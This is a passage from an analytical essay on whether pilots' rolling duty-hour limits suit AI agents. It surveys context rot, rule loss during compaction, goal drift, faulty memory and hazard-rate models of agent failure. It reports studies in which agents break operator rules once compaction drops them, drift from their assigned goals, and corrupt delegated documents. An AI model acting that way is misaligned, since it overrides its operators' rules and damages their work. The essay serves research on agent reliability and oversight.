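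That is odd, because the FAA tells Boeing in the same document that software can easily track rolling periods. Perhaps the difference is that a captain has to decide about an extension on the spot, while the airline plans most duty hours in advance, but the FAA doesn't make this argument.

The two methods can give quite different results. Suppose a pilot works an extended 16-hour day from 07:00 to 23:00, takes 32 hours off, and repeats. The proposed rule would have allowed one such day a week, while the final rule allows three, for a total of 48 hours. A fourth would bring the total to 64 hours within a 160-hour span, so the 60-hour limit blocks it. Each hour of flight duty stays in the count for exactly 168 hours, no matter how much the pilot rests afterward.

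### The same count for an agent that never sleeps

Let *u*(*s*) equal 1 whenever an AI agent is running, and suppose its operator adopts only the 60-hour weekly limit. The agent starts at hour 0, runs without a break until hour 60, and then must stop. Its first hour of work begins to leave the window at hour 168. From then on, each new hour replaces an old one, so the agent can run for another 60 hours with its total fixed at the limit. It stops at hour 228, starts again at hour 336, and can repeat this cycle indefinitely.

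A weekly limit of 60 hours, on its own, allows an agent to run for 60 hours without a break. If the worry is that agents get worse the longer they run, this is a poor way to address it. Pilots also have a limit on each shift, which stops them long before hour 60.

A per-run limit alone does not cap the weekly total. If each run may last 12 hours, an operator could restart the agent a minute after each stop and run it for nearly 168 hours a week. With both limits, the operator gets at most 60 hours a week, in runs of no more than 12. But five runs with a minute between them would still be close to a single 60-hour run, unless the restarts cleared something that matters. Aviation rules prevent this by requiring at least ten hours of rest, so copying the two limits without the rest rule would leave out a necessary part of the system.

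The rolling window matters more for agents than for pilots, because shift limits and rest periods already prevent pilots from working for days without a break. An agent limited only by a cap of 60 hours per calendar week could run for the last 60 hours of one week and the first 60 of the next, which makes 120 hours in a row. A rolling window cuts its longest possible run to 60 hours.

The limit would also slow long projects. If a job needed 264 hours of running time from a single agent, the same as the elapsed time of the whole Fermat project, the 60-hour limit would extend it from 11 days to 696 hours, or 29 days. Adding the limit of 190 hours in 672 would extend it to almost 36 days. Pilots sleep for much of their time off, but an agent's time off only delays the job unless somebody uses it to check the agent's work or clear its state.

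### The usage windows AI companies already set

AI companies already combine short and weekly windows, but they apply them to customers' accounts, not to individual agents. As of late 2026, Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists five-hour and weekly limits for the Free, Pro and Max plans. The $200-a-month Ultra plan, which the company advertises for "your longest tasks", has no five-hour limit for verified accounts, and its weekly allowance is ten times that of Pro. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported on 30 October that the company had removed the five-hour limit for these accounts and left the weekly allowance unchanged.

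OpenAI has made a similar split. In August 2026, it brought back a five-hour limit for Plus subscribers after several weeks with only a weekly one, but left it off the more expensive Pro plans "for the upcoming months" (Mendes, *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*).

Unlike the aviation count, these windows measure usage, which depends on the model, the length of the conversation and the effort setting, so a light task could run for many hours without reaching the five-hour limit. They also reset instead of rolling. Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages* shows a notice giving the day and time when the weekly limit resets. On a plan with no short limit, a customer could use a whole week's allowance just before that time and another just after it. Some OpenAI customers can earn a "banked reset", which refreshes both windows early and moves the date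 of the next weekly reset, according to *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. Starting a new chat does not reset any of these windows.

AI customers can also pay to continue past a limit, which an airline cannot do when a pilot reaches 60 hours. Subscribers to Anthropic's paid plans who have enabled usage credits can keep working after they reach a limit, at extra cost. OpenAI sells credits for the same purpose. *Beyond rate limits* (Cohen, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's system, explains that software checks each request in real time and draws on the customer's allowance before any credits.

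Cohen says the limits smooth demand and ensure fair access. OpenAI's engineering lead for Codex said the company restored the five-hour limit to spread the load on its computers and to stop casual users from accidentally using up a week's allowance.

Anthropic introduced its weekly limits in August 2025 partly because some customers were running its coding agent "continuously in the background, 24/7". According to the announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), one customer had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. The new limits still allowed far more than 60 hours a week. In an email posted in the Hacker News thread *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic told most subscribers to one plan to expect 140 to 280 hours a week with the model Sonnet 4. A week has 168 hours, so customers could reach the top of that range only by running several sessions at once.

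The companies also adjust these limits for commercial reasons, whereas pilots' duty limits would not be raised for a promotion. From May to August 2026, Anthropic ran a promotion that raised the weekly limit for its coding agent by 50% and left the five-hour limit unchanged (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*).

Usage windows show that a company can measure agents' work as it happens and act when the total reaches a limit, which answers one practical objection to cumulative limits. They are not evidence that agents need such a limit for safety. The most expensive plans even reverse the aviation arrangement by keeping the weekly limit and dropping the short one. That makes sense for controlling costs, because a weekly total caps each customer's use, but as a safety measure it would leave long unbroken runs without a separate limit.

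## What changes in an agent as it keeps running

A long unbroken run is a problem only if the agent gets worse during it. The agent's weights stay fixed, so any decline must come from the text it receives or from the files and systems it works on.

Five things can go wrong as a run gets longer: the context window fills up, compaction drops instructions, later steps build on earlier mistakes, persistent memory collects bad notes, and the agent damages outside systems. A reset removes only some of these problems, which matters for a weekly limit.

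### A fuller context window

A model produces each action from everything in its context window, so other text can reduce the influence of the few lines that matter. Researchers call the resulting decline in performance "context rot". They measure context length in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, gave four open models hard research questions and up to 100 turns, or passes through the agent's loop, to answer each one. The models could hold at least about 200,000 tokens, but their accuracy fell sharply long before they reached that limit. In longer runs, they more often gave up or offered a wrong answer that they had described as uncertain.

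Harder questions take longer to research, so some of this fall would appear even if length did no harm. But when a model failed on a question it usually answered correctly, it often failed in the same way, by giving up or guessing. In a test of shorter contexts, the model GLM-4.7 replaced its history with a summary at 32,000 tokens, and its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 33.8% to 49%. It also made more than twice as many tool calls, so part of the gain came from searching for longer. Telling the model to keep searching without shortening its history made almost no difference.

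The content of a run's history mattered as well as its length. Among runs of similar length, models generally gave up more often when more of their earlier steps had failed.

Agents can also follow some instructions less reliably as their context grows. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether 12 models followed eight formatting rules in a simulated debugging job of up to 25 turns. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. It still included a required incident number every time, so checking only for the number would have missed the violations.

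That result comes from one rule in one model. The same model obeyed a ban on the word "however" in at least 90% of trials at every length, and Gemma 4 31B followed all eight rules almost perfectly in 363 trials. Gamage did not test whether compliance with a more serious rule, such as a ban on revealing passwords, would decline at the same rate.

In Gamage's analysis, failures rose with the number of tokens, but the number of turns made no detectable difference. Gamage also compared two types of text in two models. In both, realistic descriptions of software tools did much more harm than neutral filler of similar length.

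Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, most of them from 2024, on artificial tasks such as keeping track of account balances. Performance fell as the number of steps grew, and it fell faster when Mittal shortened the context. Mittal attributes this to the models losing the record of their own earlier reasoning. This conclusion about length differs from that of Xia and colleagues, but the two needn't conflict. In a web search, the record of a dead end is mostly clutter, but in a long calculation the earlier working may still be needed.

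Emptying the context window removes all of this text, so a weekly limit would not further reduce context rot if every run started with an empty window and a fresh copy of the instructions.

### Rules lost in compaction

Compaction keeps an agent's context short, but it can delete important instructions. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two common triggers: the context approaches the model's limit, or the agent reaches a fixed number of turns or tokens. The software then prompts a model to write a summary that will help the agent continue its task. A standing rule is easy to leave out of that summary because it has little to do with the immediate task.

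*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) introduces a benchmark called ConstraintRot, which measures how often compacting an agent's history leads it to break a rule. Each session begins with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then works through a long series of harmless tasks, and the software compacts the history. Finally, the agent receives a request that would require breaking the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer.

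The request includes everything the agent needs to carry it out, so a refusal probably comes from the rule rather than missing information. A program checks the agent's final action, for example by reading the recipient's address, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone judges the agent's wording.

Chen used nine rules. Five were company policies: no outside emails, emails only in English, a set channel for status reports, a single region for deploying software, and a spending limit of $100. The other four were safety norms that many models follow without being told: bans on deleting production databases, reading secret keys, disclosing customers' personal data, and turning off security logging.

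The table shows how often seven models broke the rules, with 27 sessions behind each model's figure.

| Model | Rule never given | Rule in full view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
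| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek's model broke the rules more often after compaction than when it had never received them. Chen suggests that the summary drops the rule while making the pending task look normal. But the difference is only 16 sessions against 10, so it could easily be chance.

Chen's evidence that the missing rule caused the violations is much stronger. In 81 compacted sessions that Chen checked, agents never broke a rule that remained in the summary, but broke 40% of the rules that did not. GLM-5.1 still obeyed the rule when Chen gave it a long history without compaction. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

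The model that writes the summary seems to matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 did well in the main test because its own summaries retained the rules. But when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries of the five company policies, it broke the rules 53% of the time.

Compaction raised violations of company policies by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of safety norms by only 6. Models learn during training to refuse to disclose a customer's social security number, so they usually refuse even if the summary omits that rule. But a particular company's rule that deployments are allowed only in one region exists only in the context, so the agent loses it once the summary omits it. A safety test that covered only the well-known norms would miss most of the increase in violations.

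The losses also grow with repeated compaction. Violations rose from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds, which is worrying for agents that run for days. When Chen cut the summaries from 300 words to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

Chen's remedy is to pin the rules. The software stores them separately, keeps them out of compaction, and inserts them word for word after each summary. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0% in all seven models. With pinned rules, the agents still completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rules were simply in the context. Pinning can't protect an expectation that nobody has put into words.

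The headline rate of 30% probably overstates the risk for many agents, because Chen deliberately used short summaries. Compliance did not decline for rules in the system message, a block of instructions that software often protects from compaction. Rules that arrived in a user's message, a memory entry or a file were vulnerable. The same failure appeared in widely used agent software, including LangGraph, where violations by DeepSeek's model rose from 0% to 65%.

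Compaction can lose facts as well as rules. In a training run described in *T1* (2026), a setting error caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary to fail, leaving the agents with only a fragment of their history. They repeated work they had already finished, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

Restarting an agent restores a rule it has lost if the new run starts from the original instructions, but not if it starts from the latest summary.

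### Mistakes that later steps build on

A mistake early in a run can spoil later work that depends on it, as in any long calculation. A model's mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely, because the model was trained partly to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a history full of errors may be another error.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated this effect from the effect of length. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total:

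*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *D*(*k*ₜ),

where *k*ₜ is the word in turn *t* and *D*(*k*ₜ) is its number. The researchers then replaced the history with one that contained a chosen share of wrong answers. They scored each new addition separately, so an old error in the total did not count against the model twice.

The largest models were almost perfect even at turn 100 when there were no wrong answers in the history, but they made more new mistakes as the history contained more wrong answers. Making the models larger did not fix this, but reasoning did. Qwen3 models that wrote out their thinking before each answer were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Many agents now use reasoning models, so this may be a smaller problem than it was in 2025.

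Mittal's older models showed a similar decline on more varied tasks. Per-step accuracy averaged 0.58 in the first third of a long run and 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after making an error. Part of that fall happened because the agents built on wrong results, as a careful person would also do if they didn't notice the error.

Resetting an agent's context removes the mistakes in it, but not a wrong result that the agent has already saved to a file the next run will read.

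### Goal drift, and whether it levels off

An agent can also drift from its goal even if it does each step competently. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) reported that every agent tested tended to drift more in long runs that required it to adapt while under pressure to change goals.

Newer models do much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested eight models and variants in a stock-trading simulation from the earlier research. An agent had to maximise profit while news and messages pressed it to favour companies with low emissions. The researchers measured drift as

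0.5 − 0.5 × (*G* − *B*) / *T*,

where *G* is the money in stocks that fit the goal, *B* is the money in stocks that work against it, and *T* is the total budget. The score is 0 if all the money serves the goal and 1 if all of it works against the goal. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed at essentially zero.

Newer models were less reliable when they continued from the history of a model that had drifted from its goal. GPT-4o-mini traded for 30 steps, and then a newer model took over with that history for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which drifted on its own, continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. Drift may therefore continue after an operator restarts an agent if the new run is given the old log.

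A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, the researchers changed an agent's goal from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off instead of growing without limit. They compared each model's predictions of the next words with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a stand-in for a model that kept to its goal. They called the gap between the two *D* and fitted

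*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ.

If *b* is negative, the gap tends to move toward −*a*/*b*, the level at which it stops changing on average. For the model Llama 3.1 8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, which gives a level of about 20. When the researchers reminded the model of its goal, the level fell to 17.6.

This is much like the simple model of sleep pressure, in which the performance of a person who sleeps too little each night drops, then levels off within days. If agents behave this way, most of the harm comes early, and stopping a run after a hundred turns instead of two hundred prevents very little of it.

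The evidence for this is limited. The conversations lasted only about eight to ten turns and mostly involved older open models. In the more realistic half of the study, the researchers measured the model playing the customer, not the agent serving it. Reminders also didn't always help. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated level rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

The negative *b* is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a series that varies randomly around a fixed average gives a *b* close to −1 even though nothing is pulling it back. The flat scores are evidence against runaway drift, but only over those few turns.

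The most alarming figures on drift come from Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026), which simulated 847 multi-agent workflows over the equivalent of 3 to 18 months. Rath scored the workflows on an index of 12 measures, such as how consistently the agents used their tools. Tasks succeeded 87.3% of the time in stable workflows but 50.6% in those that had drifted, and drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These results depend on how Rath chose to model the agents, so they describe what could happen but aren't evidence of how often it happens in practice.

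### Notes that outlive the run

Persistent memory is the closest match to a pilot's sleep debt, because it survives any reset that leaves the agent's files in place. Operators keep it so that agents can learn from experience. It often helps, but an agent that writes its own notes can write bad ones.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent that kept condensing its experience into general lessons scored 43.2, while one that kept the raw records of its earlier attempts scored 76.6. Each update rewrote the previous version, so small errors compounded. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the problems its notes came from. The score rose by 26.8 points when the agent could no longer overwrite old lessons or see them while writing new ones.

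*Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) describes a similar contrast over long streams of tasks. Agents that add to their own memory get worse, while the same agents with a frozen memory stay steady. One explanation is that the notes become too similar, so the agent retrieves the wrong ones. But a measure of how closely packed the notes are in meaning did not predict the decline.

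Bad notes in an agent's memory can be hard to remove and can affect other agents. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) explains how a faulty rule in memory can shape an agent's later runs. When the agent draws new lessons from the records of those runs, it may write the same rule again, so deleting the original is not always enough. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites research in which biased evaluations stored with old runs affected later agents that shared the memory.

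Errors in an agent's memory can hurt its performance even when the memory isn't growing. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that an agent called AgentDriver performed well with a fixed memory of correct examples. When the researchers put errors into that memory at the start, the agent's performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks, although it stored nothing new.

This kind of decline depends on how often an agent updates its notes and how good the updates are. An agent that saves nothing could run for a month without declining this way, while one that rewrites its notes after every short task could decline a lot in a day.

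### Changes outside the agent

Resetting an agent and deleting all its notes doesn't undo what it has already done, which may include editing documents, sending emails, spending money or changing a database.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that simulates long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, the best models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted 25% of a document's content on average. Larger documents and longer jobs made the damage worse.

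The errors were sparse but severe, so most of the damage came in a few places. If each interaction had instead damaged the same fraction of what was still intact, a loss of 25% over 20 interactions would have meant about 1.4% each time, which a reviewer could easily miss. A fresh agent given the damaged document would have nothing in its context to show that anything was wrong.

Lasting changes are also the purpose of an agent's work, and they are dangerous mainly when nobody checks them. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem could safely build on their earlier theorems because a computer could check each proof.

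### Six months of running a business

Business simulations combine most of these effects because the agent has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents ran a single vending machine. Each task was simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over a long run. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), those runs lasted about 2,000 messages, and a later version of *Vending-Bench* covers a full simulated year.

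*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put five recent models in charge of 20 machines for 180 simulated days, with three runs per model. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan. It kept its conversation history from day to day, subject to compaction, and had a notebook that compaction did not erase.

In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly on days 136 to 165 than on days 16 to 45. In one run, the model Kimi K3 kept ordering the same bundle of 21 products, including some that weren't selling. It bought 80 more units of one of them when the warehouse already held 2,158. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, tried to distribute stock it didn't have, corrected the mistake, and repeated it five days later.

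The study can't show that the agents' decisions got worse, although this pattern looks like fatigue. Conditions in the simulation and the stock the agents had to manage both changed over time. A business might also grow more slowly because it has already made the easiest improvements.

The overall results are more encouraging, since every run made money. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of about 309,000 yuan, compared with 211,000 for a simple rule-based program, and beat that program in all three runs. It also made about 3,950 tool calls per run, more than seven times as many as Kimi K3, which finished last. The models differ in many other ways, but an agent can clearly take many actions and still do well.

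### Whether any of this follows the clock

A limit in hours makes sense if agents get worse with clock time, or with something that builds up at a steady rate. The main studies measured decline in other units.

| Study | What got worse | What the decline followed |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Accuracy in web research | Tokens, and failed attempts in the history |
| Gamage | Obedience to some bans | Tokens |
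| Chen | Obedience to rules | Compactions |
| *T1* | Memory of finished work | Failed compactions |
| Mittal | Success on tasks with many steps | Steps |
| Sinha and colleagues | Accuracy of simple additions | Turns, and errors in the history |
| Menon and colleagues | Pursuit of the original goal | Steps, with almost no decline in newer models |
| Dongre and colleagues | Agreement with a reference model | Turns, levelling off early |
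| Rath | Stability of simulated workflows | Simulated interactions |
| *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* | Performance with stored lessons | Memory updates |
| *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* | Accuracy of edited documents | Interactions |
| Shi and colleagues | Growth of a simulated business | Simulated days, cause unknown |

None of these papers found that decline followed clock hours. Clock hours could still be a useful rough measure, as duty hours are for pilots. But for pilots the link between hours and fatigue is fairly steady, since every hour on duty is an hour awake.

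For agents, the link between running time and accumulated steps and context can be very loose. An agent that is waiting for a person's approval takes no steps and adds nothing to its context. Context also grows at very different rates among working agents. In Gamage's trials, the average context at turn 5 was 2,639 tokens in one version of the job and 12,623 in another, which had more tools. If computers keep getting faster, a 12-hour run would contain more steps and compactions each year, which would loosen the link further.

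A company that runs one agent continuously on one kind of job might find that tokens, steps and compactions build up at a predictable rate. For example, it could then convert a safe number of compactions into hours. The resulting hour limit would be useful for that agent, but there is no reason to expect it to suit a different one.

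## When a cumulative limit lowers risk

Even if a company finds that hours are a fair measure of wear for its agent, a weekly limit could still be useless. Whether it helps depends on how the agent's chance of failure changes as it keeps working, and on how much of that change a restart undoes.

The hazard rate, *h*(*t*), is the chance of a failure in the next hour, given that none has happened so far. To find the expected number of failures in a week, split the week into short intervals of length Δ*t*. The chance of a failure in each interval is about *h*(*t*)Δ*t*, and these chances add up. As the intervals shrink, the sum becomes

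*N* = ∫ *h*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *t* = 168.

This assumes that the agent keeps running after a failure, so one week can contain several. The chance of a week with no failures is exp(−*N*).

In the examples that follow, a company needs an agent working all 168 hours of the week, perhaps to watch its servers. The numbers are made up for illustration.

### If the hazard stays constant

With a constant hazard of 0.001 per hour, an agent that runs all week has 168 × 0.001 = 0.168 expected failures, which gives about a 15% chance of at least one. If three copies of the agent work 56 hours each, each copy contributes 0.056 and the total is the same. Restarting the agent every hour doesn't change the total either.

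A 60-hour cap would reduce the expected failures to 0.06, but only if the other 108 hours of work were left undone. If other copies took over those hours, the total would return to 0.168. The cap would therefore lower the total only by reducing the use of agents, which may be sensible for reasons unrelated to fatigue.

### If the hazard rises during a run

Now suppose the hazard *h* grows in proportion to the time *t* since the run began, so that *h* = *at*. A run of *L* hours has *aL*²/2 expected failures, so doubling the length of a run quadruples its expected failures. An unbroken run of 168 hours has 14,112*a*.

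Suppose the operator divides the week into shorter runs, and each restart makes the agent as good as new. There are 168/*L* runs in a week, so the weekly total is

(168/*L*) × (*aL*²/2) = 84*aL*.

Runs of 60 hours give an average of 5,040*a* over many weeks, since 168 is not a multiple of 60. Runs of 12 hours give 1,008*a*, 93% less than the single long run.

A weekly limit of 60 hours would not lower risk any further than that 12-hour limit. After five 12-hour runs, the operator would have to replace the agent with a fresh copy, but restarting the original would also have given the operator a fresh agent.

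### If a restart clears only part of the wear

Pilots don't always start a shift fully rested. To model this for agents, suppose the hazard depends on an agent's "age", its accumulated wear in hours, and each restart removes only half of that age. The first 12-hour run ends at age 12, so the second starts at 6 and ends at 18, and the third starts at 9.

A run that starts at age *A* yields *a*(12*A* + 72) expected failures. Starting from fresh, the first five runs yield

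72*a* + 144*a* + 180*a* + 198*a* + 207*a* = 801*a*.

The starting age rises towards 12 and levels off there, because an agent that starts a run at 12 ends it at 24, and half of 24 is 12. Each run then yields 216*a*, so five runs yield 1,080*a*.

A deep reset clears all the wear and returns the agent to the start of this sequence. A deep reset after every five runs cuts the expected failures from 1,080*a* to 801*a*, about a quarter. Pilots are in a similar position, because ordinary rest restores them partly and a longer weekly rest clears more of the remaining fatigue.

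The table compares ways of covering the whole week. The last column sets *a* to 0.0001, so that a fresh agent's hazard reaches 0.001 per hour after ten hours.

| How agents cover 168 hours | Expected failures | If *a* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| One unbroken run | 14,112*a* | 1.41 |
| 60-hour runs, full reset each time | 5,040*a* | 0.50 |
| 12-hour runs, full reset each time | 1,008*a* | 0.10 |
| 12-hour runs, half the age survives each restart | 3,024*a* | 0.30 |
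| The same, with a deep reset once a week | 2,736*a* | 0.27 |
| The same, shared by three copies working 60, 60 and 48 hours, each with a weekly deep reset | 2,196*a* | 0.22 |

The 60-hour limit helps only in the last row, where it keeps any copy from working long after its last deep reset. The limit wouldn't help without the reset, because the total would still settle at 3,024*a* if the three copies kept their old state while sitting idle for the rest of the week.

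Shortening the runs may also work better than adding a weekly limit. With 6-hour runs and half the age carrying over after each restart, the weekly total settles at 1,512*a* without any deep reset. An operator who could easily restart the agent that often would have no strong reason to count weekly hours.

A per-run limit fails if ordinary restarts leave some of the wear in place, as they may with bad notes in persistent memory. This is the strongest case for a cumulative limit on agents. Suppose the hazard is *b* times the hours worked since the last deep reset, however the operator divides them into runs. An agent that works 60 hours a week yields 1,800*b* expected failures in the first week, 5,400*b* in the second and 9,000*b* in the third. A weekly deep reset holds every week to 1,800*b*, which no per-run limit can do.

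### Ord's half-life

The main evidence on agents' hazard rates comes from the task data METR collected to measure time horizons. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, noticed that a constant hazard rate would explain much of this data. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a day's work, it would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it must succeed on both days.

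If *T* is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*).

Ord's explanation was that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. This would also suggest that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Under the formula, the 80% time horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough given the noise. The constant-hazard curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two.

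People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, it would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at fixing their earlier mistakes. Or the data may have mixed people of different abilities, which can make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

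Like the time horizon, Ord's half-life counts human working time, so it doesn't fit directly into the 168-hour examples.

### A falling hazard, and why Ord changed his mind

Hamilton (2026) fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the statistics of how long things last:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*).

Here *s* sets the time scale and *k* sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and rises if *k* is above 1, with *k* = 2 giving the steady rise in the examples above. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail.

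Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most capable models and about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

If the hazard fell during a run, the argument for short runs would reverse. Suppose *k* were 0.6 in running hours as well. Fourteen 12-hour runs would then produce about 2.9 (14^0.4) times as many expected failures as one 168-hour run, because each restart would return the agent to its riskiest stage. A person who takes over a half-finished project every morning might have the same problem.

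But the evidence for a falling hazard was weaker than it looked. Hamilton warned that the time a task takes a human is almost the same thing as its difficulty in these data, so the curves can't easily separate the effect of working longer from the effect of a harder task. The Weibull curve also had no clear advantage over METR's logistic curve, since each fitted better for seven of the models.

METR (2026) later compared about a dozen ways of fitting the data by leaving out groups of related tasks and predicting the results on those tasks. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's usual one. But Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the task length for 99% success at one twentieth of what METR's curve implies, and the data don't show which is right.

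### What repeated runs can show

A deeper problem with reading a hazard rate off these curves is that METR gives agents many tasks of different lengths, but never the same task at two lengths. A curve fitted to such data can fall slowly just because some tasks are easier than others.

Suppose, for example, that half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 1 per human-hour and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.1. The average success rate is 64% for one-hour tasks, 48% for two-hour tasks and 22% for eight-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, a 64% success rate at one hour would imply about 3% at eight. Anyone who saw only the averages could conclude that agents get safer the longer they work on a task, although the hazard never changes within any task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

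*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of the kind METR or Hamilton fitted, however accurate, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Hamilton's values of *k* are only lower bounds on the value within a task.

Zhao gets around this by using METR's repeated runs of each task. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 48%, the same as the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. The chances are equal because requiring two successes doubles the total hazard, and so does doubling the length of the task if the hazard is constant.

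Doubling a task's total hazard takes less than twice the length if the hazard rises during the task, and more than twice if it falls. In Zhao's model, the total doubles at 2^(1/*k*) times the original length, so comparing success rates at the original length and at twice that length gives an estimate of *k*.

Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data, an older one with 33 models and a newer one with 20. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval fell entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard. For the typical leading model, the matching length was only about 1.3 times the original in the older release and 1.4 times in the newer, which suggests a rising hazard.

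Runs launched together might have similar results because they share a fault, such as a broken server, which would make the hazard seem to rise. To check for this, Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. All five leading models in the older release, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, still had intervals entirely within the range that indicates a rising hazard. In the newer release, so did three of the five leading models with enough data.

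The result depends on how METR determined the time each task takes. Some times come from people who completed the tasks, and others are METR's estimates. When Zhao used only the tasks in the newer release that people had completed, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely on the rising side.

Even a reliable estimate of *k* above 1 wouldn't prove that running longer makes agents more likely to fail. Long tasks could be harder than their length suggests, or the time a task takes a human could be an imprecise measure of its difficulty for agents. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, and failed on every attempt at another third. Success on these tasks therefore seems to depend more on which task the agent is given than on how long it has been running. Fithian's finding about short tasks also suggests that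 human time doesn't consistently track difficulty for agents.

Zhao proposes giving agents the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each. Researchers could also insert errors, as Sinha and colleagues did in simple addition tasks, to see whether the agents recover.

### What newer results add

Figures from inside AI companies show that agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If a company pooled such different jobs in one curve, the hazard could easily appear to fall even if it didn't fall for any one kind of job.

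The hazard may also be much higher in real work than in METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's internal results with METR-style horizons that forecasters extrapolate from a benchmark index, not with METR's own measurements. For an 80% chance of success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's. With a constant hazard, that would mean 33 times as many failures per human-hour as the extrapolations imply. The comparison doesn't show whether the hazard rises or falls.

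None of this evidence tests the pilots' case. The data contain no carry-over between runs, and in March 2026 METR's suite had no task longer than 30 human-hours. A firm value of *k* would help an operator choose a per-run limit, but it wouldn't show whether the fifth run of a week is riskier than the first. The experiments on persistent memory are more relevant, but they measured scores over tasks and updates, not failures per hour, so they don't give the fraction of wear that survives a restart.

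The strongest argument for a weekly limit on agents therefore relies on a plausible mechanism, not a measured hazard rate. An operator could measure the rate by running the same tasks many times on both an agent with a week of accumulated notes and a fresh copy. If the two fail equally often, the weekly deep reset isn't lowering the risk of failure.

### Failing a task and causing harm

A failure in METR's data is a task the agent doesn't complete successfully. An agent that gives up in the first minute has failed without hurting anyone, and another might leak customers' data while completing its task. The hazard rate for failed tasks could therefore fall while the hazard rate for harmful acts rises, or vice versa.

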